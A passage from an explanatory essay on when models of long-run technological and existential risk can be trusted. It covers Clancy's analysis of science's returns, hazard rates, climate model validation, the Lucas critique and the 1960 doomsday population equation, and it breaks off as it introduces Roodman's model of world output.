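# Extrapolating technological risk beyond historical experience: when a model predicts and when it is a thought experiment

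## What a model of long-run technological risk is

A model of long-run technological risk is a set of equations for estimating how likely a technology is to cause a catastrophe, usually over decades or centuries, and how that danger compares with the technology's benefits. Economists use such models to ask whether faster growth is worth its risks. Philosophers and forecasters use them to quantify dangers such as nuclear war or engineered viruses. The worry goes back at least to 1955, when the mathematician John von Neumann argued in his essay "Can We Survive Technology?" that new inventions were spreading the effects of any misuse worldwide, and that nobody could keep the useful inventions apart from the harmful ones for long.

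Many of these models concern an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so modelers can't estimate its probability by counting past cases, the way insurers do for house fires, and must base their estimates on something else.

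### Assumptions, equations and parameters

A quantitative model starts from assumptions about how some part of the world works. The modeller writes them as equations, supplies the numbers that the equations need, and computes an output. Take average income. Suppose that it grows by the same proportion every year. As an equation, this is

y(t) = y(0) × (1 + g)^t

where y(0) is income at the start, t is the number of years since then and g is the growth rate. The growth rate is a parameter: a number that the equation requires but does not supply.

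In this case the parameter can come from data. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) lists world income per person from the Penn World Table, a standard international dataset. In 2017 dollars, it was $5,760 in 1970 and $16,552 in 2019, which implies a growth rate of about 2.2% a year. Statisticians usually fit a parameter to all the observations at once, choosing the value that brings the equation closest to them, but the principle is the same.

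The growth rate lets one estimate income for a year between the two endpoints, which is called interpolation. For 1990 the equation gives about $8,900, against a recorded $8,335, and for 2010 about $13,700, against a recorded $14,181. Both estimates are within 7% of the recorded figures.

Extrapolation applies the fitted relation to cases outside the observed range. Extended forward, the same equation gives an income per person of roughly $95,000 in 2100 and hundreds of millions of dollars five centuries after the last observation. These results have weaker support than those for 1970 to 2019, where observations on both sides constrain the curve. Beyond 2019, the modeller has only the assumption that growth stays proportional. Someone might doubt whether the right rate is 2.2% or 1.8%, but a deeper doubt is whether income follows a curve of this shape at all. Doubt about the form of the equations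 is called structural uncertainty.

Extrapolation can go beyond the observed range in time or in the kind of technology. A relation fitted to the technologies of the past fifty years may be a poor guide to a new technology that differs from all of them, even if it arrives next year. Models of unprecedented danger often extrapolate in both ways.

Many parameters in these models have no data behind them, and the modeller has to supply them by judgement. Clancy needed the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a usable guide to the effects of policy. (He calls this leaving the current "epistemic regime".) He settled on 2%, and he built the figure from three pieces:

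- about 1.6% a year for the arrival of transformative AI, which he chose from within the range of opinion on a panel that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, his employer, had assembled for an essay contest;
- 0.08% for human extinction from causes other than AI, which he derived from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord;
- 0.3% for a major break in economic history, on the grounds that one study found a single such break in the roughly 300 years since 1700.

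Forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk implied a lower chance, between 0.05% and 0.7% a year. Clancy thought that range too low, partly because the tournament's questions went no further than 2100 and partly because the ones he could use covered only two ways the world might change, catastrophe and explosive economic growth. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a higher figure also suited his inclination to be humble about projecting far ahead, but he granted that someone could then ask why he had not picked 5%.

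Clancy estimates that scientific research takes about 74 years to improve the life of the average person worldwide. If the chance of leaving the regime is 2% a year, there is a 22% chance that past trends still hold by then. At 0.2% a year, near the middle of the tournament's range, the chance is 86%, so benefits that arrive in 74 years count for almost four times as much. A reader cannot tell from the model's final output that the yearly chance came from a panel's opinions and a modeller's temperament, while another input came from national accounts.

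### The hazard rate

Most of these models centre on the hazard rate, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. If h is the hazard rate for one year, the probability of getting through that year is 1 − h. If the hazard rate is the same every year, the probability of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n.

At a constant 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, the probability of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90%. At 1% a year it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Adding the yearly risks at 1% would wrongly imply that catastrophe is certain within a century. The sum is too high because a catastrophe can happen in a given year only if none has happened already. The error is small for small risks over short periods. At 0.1% a year, adding gives a 10% risk over a century, and the true figure is 9.5%.

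| Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Average wait for the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 years |

Modellers also run the calculation backwards, because people tend to state their beliefs about long periods ("a one in ten chance by mid-century") while the equations use a yearly probability. If P is the probability that the event happens within n years, the constant yearly probability is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Clancy did this with the views of the Open Philanthropy panel, whose members gave probabilities from about 10% to about 45% that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most of what people can do) would arrive by 2043. Over twenty years, those are equivalent to yearly probabilities of about 0.5% and 3%.

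The conversion assumes that the chance is equal in every year, which the panel members never stated. Someone who gives a 45% chance by 2043 may think that almost all of that probability falls in the last five years. Clancy says he is not confident that the rate is constant, but he assumes it is because this simplifies the model.

A common alternative lets the hazard rate rise and fall. The time of perils is a limited period in which technology makes the hazard rate unusually high, because people can destroy themselves but don't yet have adequate protection. Clancy uses the phrase more narrowly, for a period that begins when biology advances far enough for small groups to engineer and release deadly viruses. He allows that this period might never end.

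The chance of surviving over long periods depends heavily on whether the period of high risk ends. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year for the next century and then drops to 0.001%. The chance of surviving a thousand years is about 36%. If the rate stays at 1% throughout, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Both assumptions give the same figures for the first hundred years, so nobody could tell which was right even from a complete record of the coming century.

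A 0.1% yearly risk of death for each person can describe two different situations. Pandemics might kill one person in a thousand every year while humanity carries on, or each year might bring a one in a thousand chance that everyone dies, with most years passing without harm. An individual faces the same odds in both cases, but only the second carries a nearly 10% chance that nobody is left after a century. Clancy models the two kinds of risk separately and reaches different conclusions for each.

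### Prediction, projection and thought experiment

Two people can get the same number from the same model and mean different things by it. Climate scientists have had to be careful about this because the climate of 2100 depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people choose to emit. *Annex VII* (2021), a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a projection as a possible future course of some quantity, often computed with a model. Unlike a prediction, a projection is conditional on assumptions, for example about technology or the economy, that may or may not come true. The IPCC's later *Annex I Glossary* adds that scenarios, the sets of assumptions used in such work, are neither predictions nor forecasts.

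A prediction is a claim that something will happen, with a stated probability, while a projection is a claim that it will happen if certain conditions hold. To turn a projection into a prediction, someone has to say how likely the conditions are, and people often do this without noticing. The World Bank notes in its climate glossary that a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely". Usage also varies between fields. In the US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), "prediction" refers to a computer model's output, while other writers reserve the word for cases where no data exist.

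A thought experiment makes a weaker claim than either. The person who runs it says only that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. She need not believe the assumptions, and she need not believe that the equations describe how the world works. Someone who offers a projection does vouch for the equations: if emissions follow this path, she says, the planet really will warm by about this much. (Philosophers disagree about what thought experiments can teach, and a later section takes up their accounts.)

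The survival arithmetic can serve all three purposes. "There is a 10% chance that civilisation will end within a century" is a prediction. "If the tools for making viruses become cheap and governments do nothing to control them, there is a 10% chance that civilisation will end within a century" is a projection. "Anyone who believes the risk is a constant 0.1% a year must also believe it is about 10% over a century" is the conclusion of a thought experiment.

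The figure is the same each time, but different things would count against it. To judge the prediction, we would want a record of how often similar predictions had come true, because the outcome of a single century would be little evidence for or against a probability of 10%. The same is true of the projection, which could not be tested at all if governments did act. The thought experiment fails only if its reasoning contains a mistake, which it does not here, but its conclusion gives no reason to think that the risk is in fact 0.1% a year.

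### Clancy's statement of the question

The clearest statement of the problem comes near the end of Clancy's report. He asked whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science in general, given that faster science makes people richer and healthier but might also let terrorists engineer a pandemic sooner. His model compares historical benefits with forecasts of future harm. By section 11.2, he had estimated a roughly 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, though he called such precision "a bit of a fiction". The natural next step was to combine that probability with an estimate of the value of humanity's long-run future to reach an overall verdict.

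He was reluctant to take it. His first reason was "a general aversion to model-based extrapolation a long way away from historical experience". The next few sentences contain three claims.

Clancy distinguishes models of long-run technological risk from models of physical systems, for which he writes there is very strong evidence of predictive power. Physical models encode rules such as Maxwell's equations or the conservation of mass, as the National Research Council points out, and no comparable law governs how often people will misuse a technology that does not exist yet. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy contrasted his work with that of physicists working out whether they will see a Higgs boson, and called his own exercise a set of "quantitative thought experiments".

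He then says that the models help people to think through whether their quantitative judgements are consistent with one another. A person may have one view about the value of medical progress, another about the danger of engineered viruses and a third about how much distant generations matter. Each can seem reasonable alone, but a model shows what they imply together, and she may find that she cannot hold all three and still support the policy she favours.

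The last claim is about the world. Clancy's preferred reading of his results is that historical trends in the benefits of science very likely outweigh sensible forecasts of the risk, though he sees a non-negligible probability that this is wrong and that faster science would do harm. The conclusion also depends a good deal on which forecasts count as sensible. The specialists in the 2022 tournament gave far higher risks of extinction than the generalist forecasters did, and Clancy puts the odds at about three to one that the generalists are closer to the truth.

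A reader can accept or reject each of these claims separately. Someone might agree that the models cannot predict and also think they are useless for checking consistency, because people are so unsure of the inputs that they can remove any contradiction by adjusting a number. Another reader might agree with everything Clancy says about models but reject his conclusion about science, because she doubts that the record of past technologies bears on engineered viruses or because she trusts the specialists. A third might give his model no weight but share his optimism because they trust the historical record.

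## Why physical models can be tested and models of unprecedented risk mostly cannot

Clancy contrasts his work with models of physical systems, but he doesn't spell out what separates the two. The argument behind the contrast could go like this:

1. People have reason to trust a model outside its data if the model has repeatedly matched new observations, or if its equations express laws that still hold there.
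2. Models of unprecedented technological risk have neither kind of support. The event has never occurred, it would end the observations if it did, and its probability depends on institutions and inventions that change.
3. So the outputs of these models have not earned that trust.

An untested estimate may still be correct, since a modeller with good judgement might come close to the truth. The conclusion is about how much weight to give a number because a model produced it.

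Validating a model means testing its output against observations that the modeller did not use to build it. The test needs separate observations because a modeller can usually adjust a model until it fits the data she already has.

### Weather forecasts and eclipses

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow will know by the end of tomorrow whether it rained. One dry day proves little, since an 80% forecast should miss one time in five. But over a few years, she can check whether it rained on about 80% of the days for which she forecast an 80% chance.

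Forecasters also score each forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters need a baseline to interpret a model's average score. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who says 20% every day will average 0.16, so a weather model is useful there only if it averages less than that. Meteorologists can make this comparison separately for forecasts one, three and ten days ahead to learn how far ahead the model is useful.

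Weather modellers have many forecasts to check against outcomes. The US National Weather Service produces about 10 million a year, according to a figure that the historian of science Naomi Oreskes cites in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. She credits modellers' success at predicting the weather as much to repeatedly correcting their models after bad forecasts as to physical law.

Astronomers predict solar eclipses even more accurately, to the minute, because only three bodies matter, their sizes and orbits barely change, and eclipses recur often enough for astronomers to discover their mistakes. But Oreskes also draws a warning from the history of astronomy. The Ptolemaic system, which put the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets more accurately than Copernicus's sun-centred system did, until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits decades later. Its record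 was a good reason to trust it about where Mars would appear in the sky next spring, but it would have been useless for steering a spacecraft there.

Well-tested laws can support predictions of events that nobody has seen. No asteroid large enough to end civilisation has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers can work out whether a particular asteroid is likely to hit in the next few decades. They can measure its orbit, and the law of gravity that applies to the planets also applies to it. Models of technological risk have no such law to rely on when there is no precedent.

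### How past climate projections turned out

Climate models are harder to test than weather models because each projection takes decades to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970. It compared each one only with temperatures from after its publication, up to 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. The modellers could not have adjusted their models to fit those temperatures.

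The team counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A projection can fail this test even if the physics in the model is right, because the modeller assumed the wrong emissions. The team thought climate modellers could not reasonably be expected to foresee those, so they ran a second comparison based on forcing, the change that emissions and other influences make to the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. For both the model and the real world, they worked out how much warming accompanied each unit of forcing from human activity, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

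implied warming from a doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a modeller expected forcing to rise by 1.5 watts and projected 0.9°C of warming, but forcing rose by only 1 watt and the world warmed by 0.6°C. Her projection was 50% too high because she overestimated the forcing. Her model still had the right response to forcing, since it matched the observed warming of 0.6°C per watt, or about 2.2°C for a doubling.

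On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best known is from James Hansen's 1988 model, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. His middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, partly because it assumed forcing would rise 27% faster than it did. After correcting for that difference, the model was roughly a fifth too sensitive to forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

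The adjustment did not improve every result, and the projections' average skill score was 0.69 both before and after it. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. Several modellers in the 1970s had assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which ignores the oceans' slow uptake of heat and makes a model too sensitive. They had also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors largely cancelled, so their projected temperatures came out close to the record.

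The seventeen projections also amount to fewer than seventeen independent tests, because they cover overlapping decades of a single planet's history and the modellers shared much of the same physics. Beating a forecast of no change is easy once everyone knows that the world is warming. The early projections are more impressive because in the 1970s many scientists thought that the world had been cooling for decades, so a forecast that extended the recent trend would have got the direction wrong.

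RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists that counts one of the evaluation's authors among its writers, concluded that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The evidence since then is more mixed:

- **Sea level.** The IPCC's 1996 report gave 8 cm as the most likely rise over a period in which satellites went on to measure 9 cm, heise online reported in *Climate change*. The report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm.
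- **Hansen's 1988 model.** RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which the site updated in January 2026, puts warming in the middle scenario at 0.29°C per decade since 1984, against 0.23°C observed. The excess is about a quarter.
- **Newer models.** In a December 2025 analysis that Skeptical Science republished as *Comparing climate models with observations*, Zeke Hausfather found that the latest generation of models had, on average, warmed 23% to 25% faster than the world since 1970. The generation from about 2004 matched the whole period well but was too slow for trends that start after the 1990s.

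Hausfather thinks natural variability probably explains part of the fast warming of the past 15 years, and that it is too early to say which generation of models is more accurate. Scientists have still not settled the question. In August 2026 Aris, in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, reported a claim that the accurate models were the ones researchers had set aside for projecting too much warming. Comparing the latest models with warming since 1970 is also a weaker test than the 2020 evaluation, because the modellers already knew most of the temperatures.

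The same climate models' good record on global average temperature does not extend to everything else they simulate. In 2013 RealClimate listed Arctic sea ice, which melted much too slowly in one generation of models, and temperatures high above the tropics, which rose too fast in the next.

### The tested range and the range of use

In engineering, a model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with measurements. Its application domain is the range in which people want to use it. If the application domain lies inside the validation domain, a good test record is strong evidence. If it lies outside, someone has to argue that the model still works there.

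Suppose an engineer tests a model of a steel beam with loads of up to 10 tonnes and finds that the beam bends in proportion to the load, as the model predicts. She can be confident in the model's prediction for 7 tonnes. At 30 tonnes the steel may bend permanently or break, and her equation covers neither because it only describes bending that reverses when the load is removed. More tests below 10 tonnes would not reveal this, but she can stretch small samples of the same steel until they fail and learn roughly where her equation stops working.

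The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives an example closer to a catastrophe. Scientists want to know how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a local nuclear reactor, without waiting for one to happen. They can check their model against the spread of other materials in other places. If those places were fairly flat and the reactor stands in more complicated terrain, the model's success in those places may only weakly support its predictions for the reactor.

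Climate projections for 2100 also go beyond the validation domain, since the world has not been that warm since thermometer records began. Climate scientists trust their models there to the extent that they expect the physics of heat and radiation to stay the same. They are less sure about clouds and ice sheets, which the models approximate more crudely.

There are no data against which to test a model of the probability that an engineered virus causes human extinction. An engineer can use measurements of a structure under a 10-tonne load to estimate how it will behave under 30 tonnes, and can break small samples of the material, but a modeller of extinction risk has no equivalent measurements or tests.

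### The objection that nobody can verify any model of nature

The contrast between physical models and models of unprecedented risk may be less sharp than it has looked so far. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true.

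Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as arithmetic, whose description leaves out nothing relevant. Natural systems are open. A model of groundwater needs to include how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists have measured this at only a few points and have to make assumptions about the rest. When the model fails, they often can't tell whether the central idea or one of those assumptions is wrong.

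Even when a model fits the data, a different model might have fitted them too. A falling water table could be the result of low rainfall and light pumping, or of normal rainfall and heavy pumping. Two modellers could each reproduce the record perfectly and still disagree about what will happen if the pumps stop. Errors in a model can also cancel without anyone noticing, as they did in the climate models of the 1970s.

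The three writers criticised how their field validated models. Some hydrologists divided their data into two parts, adjusted the model to fit the first and tested it on the second. This is sound in principle, but the model usually failed the test, and the hydrologists then adjusted it to fit the second part too, which left no independent data to test it on. In a review of five studies that checked supposedly validated groundwater models years later, none of the models had predicted the future accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in conditions.

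The logical part of this objection is weaker than it seems, because it applies to every general claim about the world, including the law of gravity, and we still have far better grounds for predicting the next eclipse than the next war. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model to a degree, and that a larger and more varied set of successes makes the model more likely to be sound.

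The failed groundwater models are more troubling for Clancy's contrast because the physics of groundwater is well established. The argument's first premise needs qualifying, since physical laws are not enough without good information about the conditions in which they operate. Models of social subjects can also be trustworthy. Life insurers, for example, predict how many of their customers will die next year, and they find out every year how accurate they were.

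### Whether the difference is one of kind or degree

Parker compares models by whether they are adequate for a purpose, not by whether they are true. A model is adequate if people who use it in a certain way, in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose. One of her examples is a model that forecasters use to predict whether the sea will rise to a hazardous level at particular places on the US coast during a hurricane in the next 48 hours. It could be adequate for that purpose but inadequate in a different climate or for people using a different method.

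Researchers already treat climate models this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a paper for a 2022 philosophy of science conference, describes how climate scientists gave some of the latest models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for certain other quantities.

The strongest evidence that a model is adequate comes from testing it directly on a sample of its intended uses. Weather forecasters do this daily. Many climate projections can't be tested directly, because modellers project the results of several emissions paths and the world will follow at most one. For these projections, scientists rely on indirect tests, such as the 2020 evaluation, and on what they know about how the model was built and how well its components perform.

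On this view, a weather model and a model of extinction risk differ in degree, though the difference is extreme. Both are imperfect pictures of open systems, and the same kinds of evidence would count for either. But there are no direct tests of an estimate of the yearly probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, and the available indirect tests involve events that differ from the catastrophe in ways that probably matter. Users of a poor groundwater model can at least discover from its record that it is poor.

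The same risk model might be adequate for another purpose. Parker's list includes exploring the implications of a new theory, which a modeller can do even if no forecast comes true.

### Why waiting does not produce a test

A weather office can check even its estimates of rare events. If forecasters give an event a 0.1% chance on 10,000 occasions, it should happen about ten times. If it happens twenty times, they have probably underestimated the risk and can correct the model.

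Nobody can test estimates of extinction risk this way. A modeller gets one observation a year, and she would expect a safe year whether the annual risk is 0.1% or 0.2%. Extinction would be the first clear evidence against the lower estimate, and nobody would be left to revise it. Models of catastrophes that leave survivors are a little easier to test, but the survivors would have only one case to learn from and might live under very different institutions afterwards.

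Changing institutions make prediction difficult even when data are plentiful. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation fitted to past behaviour can break down when policy changes, because people adjust their expectations and behave differently. He was mainly criticising the use of fitted economic models to choose between policies. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, and the standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment.

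Suppose that unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and that it falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. (Prices rise faster than the wages that workers agreed to, so employers find it profitable to hire.) For decades inflation averages 2% and everyone expects 2%. In years when it happens to reach 4%, unemployment is 5%. An economist who plots these years will find that a simple equation fits them perfectly:

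unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

The government reads her work and decides to keep inflation at 6%, where the equation predicts 4% unemployment. This works briefly, but then workers and employers come to expect 6% inflation and set wages accordingly, and unemployment returns to 6%. The equation was correct for every year in the data, but it failed because the new policy changed the expectations that had produced those data. More observations from the old policy would not have revealed the problem.

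Models of technological risk have the same problem. If dangerous biological tools spread, governments may screen the people who buy them, and a forecast of misuse based on the earlier, laxer period would be too high. If decades pass without an attack, governments may cut the budgets that helped to prevent one, and a forecast based on those decades would be too low. A published estimate can also change the outcome if it frightens people into acting. Speeding up science, the policy considered in Clancy's report, would be a deliberate change to the system that produced the data.

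Economists often respond by building models from features they expect to survive a change of policy, such as what people want and what they can produce. A risk modeller could similarly write an equation for how governments react to danger. But she would have to supply numbers for that reaction without having observed it, because governments have never faced the danger in question.

The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect fitted relations to change, but it does not show how large the change will be or that every relation will break down. Some habits survive many changes of government. Human behaviour also causes models with good physics to fail. Oreskes reports that the hydrologist Leonard Konikow found that groundwater models commonly failed because people had changed how much they pumped, irrigated or built.

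Human behaviour entered the climate models as an input, so Hausfather and colleagues could measure the actual forcing afterwards and test whether the physics was right given that forcing. A similar adjustment would not work for a model of engineered pandemics, because removing the decisions of attackers, scientists and governments would leave some biology but no estimate of how often an attack will happen.

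### Testing a risk model in parts

A defender of these models can reply that researchers could test them part by part. Parker notes that some engineers test the components of a computer model separately and set the standards in advance, for example that one component's result must fall within 5% of the measured value. Much of a risk model might pass such tests. Researchers can check a forecast of income growth, the price of making DNA, how fast known viruses spread or how long companies take to produce a vaccine. They have also scored some forecasters on short-term questions, though a later section covers how well those scores indicate accuracy about risks a century away.

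The reply is right about these parts, and it means that the second premise is too strong if it covers everything inside a model. But an estimate of catastrophe also needs quantities that nobody can test in this way:

- how often people would misuse a capability that does not exist yet
- how likely a very deadly event is to kill everyone, including people on remote islands and in shelters
- whether the hazard rate will stay the same, rise or fall as the technology and the defences against it change
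- how the components depend on one another in conditions that have never arisen

Untested quantities can account for most of the uncertainty in a risk estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have the skill to make a dangerous virus, that one attempt in ten works, and that half of the working viruses escape early containment. Nobody knows how likely a skilled person is to try in a given year, and reasonable guesses run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. Multiplying the four numbers puts the yearly chance of an uncontained outbreak between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2 million. If each of the three measured numbers could also be off by 10%, the range would be about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2.7 million. Measuring those three perfectly would narrow the range only from 1,800-fold to 1,000-fold, because the likelihood of an attempt would still be unknown.

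Dependence between components is harder to see. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If their failures are independent, they fail together one time in 10,000. If half the failures of each come from a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both, they fail together about one time in 200. Someone who tested each safeguard on its own would record a 1% failure rate in either case and could be wrong about the combined risk by a factor of 50. She could test the two together if they already existed, but for safeguards against a future technology she has to guess how many of their failures would have a shared cause.

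A modeller might try to make an untestable step more manageable by dividing it into smaller ones, such as acquiring the skill, forming the intention and avoiding detection. This can expose a step she had forgotten, but it also adds numbers that need evidence. Oreskes calls a related difficulty the complexity paradox: the more real-world processes modellers include, the harder it is to know whether a test of the model means anything. She cites a 1973 study of models that track radioactive material through ecosystems. Adding variables to these models reduced the systematic error from any single one. But it increased the total uncertainty, even though the ecologists could measure the variables, because the measurement errors accumulated.

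## How extrapolated curves go wrong outside their data

Measuring a model's inputs more carefully helps only if its equations have the right form, and past data often aren't enough to determine that form. Suppose a town grows from 10,000 people to 15,000 in twenty years, and a planner wants to predict its population forty years after that. She considers three curves that pass through both figures.

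On the exponential curve, the town always grows at the same percentage rate. On the logistic curve, the rate falls as the town approaches a ceiling, which she sets at 30,000. On the hyperbolic curve, the rate rises as the town gets bigger, perhaps because a larger town attracts more employers.

| Curve | Equation (t in years) | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 30,000 / (1 + 2 × 0.5^(t/20)) | 12,400 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
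| Exponential | 10,000 × 1.5^(t/20) | 12,200 | 15,000 | 22,500 | 33,800 |
| Hyperbolic | 10,000 / (1 − t/60) | 12,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | infinite |

Halfway through the record the curves differ by only about 400 people, so she can't tell which is right from a census that is off by a few percent. The curves differ in how growth depends on the town's size, and she has little evidence about that because the town has grown by only 50%.

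Now suppose the census in year 20 missed 300 people. If she is using the exponential curve, correcting the error raises her figure for year 60 from 33,800 to 35,800, or by 6%. This is parameter error, and better data would reduce it. Her doubt about which curve to use is structural uncertainty, and it leaves her with anything from 24,000 people to infinitely many. A statistician's margin of error usually covers only parameter error, because she calculates it on the assumption that her chosen curve is right. (Climate modellers have less freedom to choose a curve, since the physics of heat and radiation rules most of them out.)

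### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) extrapolated a hyperbolic curve and calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

They started from the usual equation for a growing population, in which N is the number of people and a is the growth rate:

dN/dt = a × N

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. This gives a logistic curve, which matches fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. The Illinois team thought that humans might be different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population could organise itself better against the dangers of nature, so the growth rate might rise with the number of people:

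a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the values that brought the curve closest to them. The best value of k was 0.990, which means that doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate. The fitted curve was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, a close fit for two thousand years of rough population figures.

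On this curve, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, and the two after that about 17 and 8. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 67 years, so the population becomes infinite at the end of them. The table compares the equation's results with approximate United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population from the equation | UN estimate | Yearly growth from the equation |
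|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

A month before the predicted date, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gave the UN's figure for world population as around 8.3 billion. The 1960 equation gives about 2 trillion for that month.

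For three decades the equation did well. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographic projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The real population was even larger than the equation implied. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994. The curve overtook the real population at about that time.

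These were real tests, but checking the growth rate instead of the total would have revealed the problem sooner. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell, while the equation required a rate of 2.1% by 1980 and a higher one every year afterwards. The problem took longer to appear in the total because the total had started above the curve and includes everyone born in earlier decades.

For most of history, people who learned to grow more food had more surviving children. That link between prosperity and births failed in the past century or so, as people in most of the world became richer and had fewer children. The average woman had four children in the mid-1970s and has about 2.2 today, according to *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The UN now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

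The team's margin of error, 5.5 years either side of 2026.87, did not cover this possibility. It measured how precisely the data fixed the date on a hyperbolic curve, and the population had stopped following one. If we move the date to either end of that range and leave the other numbers unchanged, the equation gives 15 billion or 131 billion people for 2020, when the real figure was just under 8 billion.

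They also argued that the extrapolation was safe. Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, they wrote, and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they needed to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That figure is correct in calendar years, but calendar years are a poor measure here because their central assumption concerned the effect of population size. Two thousand years of data contained about five doublings of the population, and the equation puts the next five in the 67 years after 1958. They were extrapolating to a population many times larger than any on record.

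A logistic curve might not have served them better. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted one to the US census and put the maximum population at about 197 million, which the country passed in the 1960s. Demographers who study births and deaths directly have also made many mistakes. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, Keyfitz (1982) reports comparing 1,000 population forecasts with what happened and finding "ample room for improvement".

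### Whether the team meant it

The 1960 paper can be read in more than one way. According to a line under its title, the population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it has for two thousand years, which is a projection. But the team also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and expressed considerable confidence that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations.

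TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. He wanted people to see that any population that grows at an ever faster rate is heading for trouble. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half.

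The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers to find out what he had intended. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern 2026) describes von Foerster as a trained magician who never broke character, even in his replies to critics. The team first wrote that our descendants would "choke" to death, then changed this to "be squeezed", which MacEachern thinks is clearer and funnier. But von Foerster also replied seriously to a woman in Nova Scotia who had told him about women forced to bear children they did not want, and he promised to use what influence he had on their behalf. MacEachern does not think the letters settle what von Foerster intended.

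The equation was wrong as a prediction, but that doesn't refute it as a projection of what would happen if the population kept growing as it had before, because growth did not continue that way. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate today is slightly less than half what it was in 1960, about the cut the team asked for. The population is still rising, partly because the large generations born earlier are now having children and partly because people live longer.

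### Roodman's model of the world economy

Economic output stayed closer to its accelerating path than population did. Roodman studied that path for Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it indicated the capacity to innovate better than population did.

His data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. For the earliest date, he multiplied an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, a standard figure for subsistence income, and got $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. His figure for 2019 was $73.6 trillion. Most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so the early figures are mainly population estimates, which scholars have had to infer from scattered evidence such as Roman and Chinese censuses.

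Roodman first fitted a smooth curve. The values he reports for it imply an equation of roughly this form:

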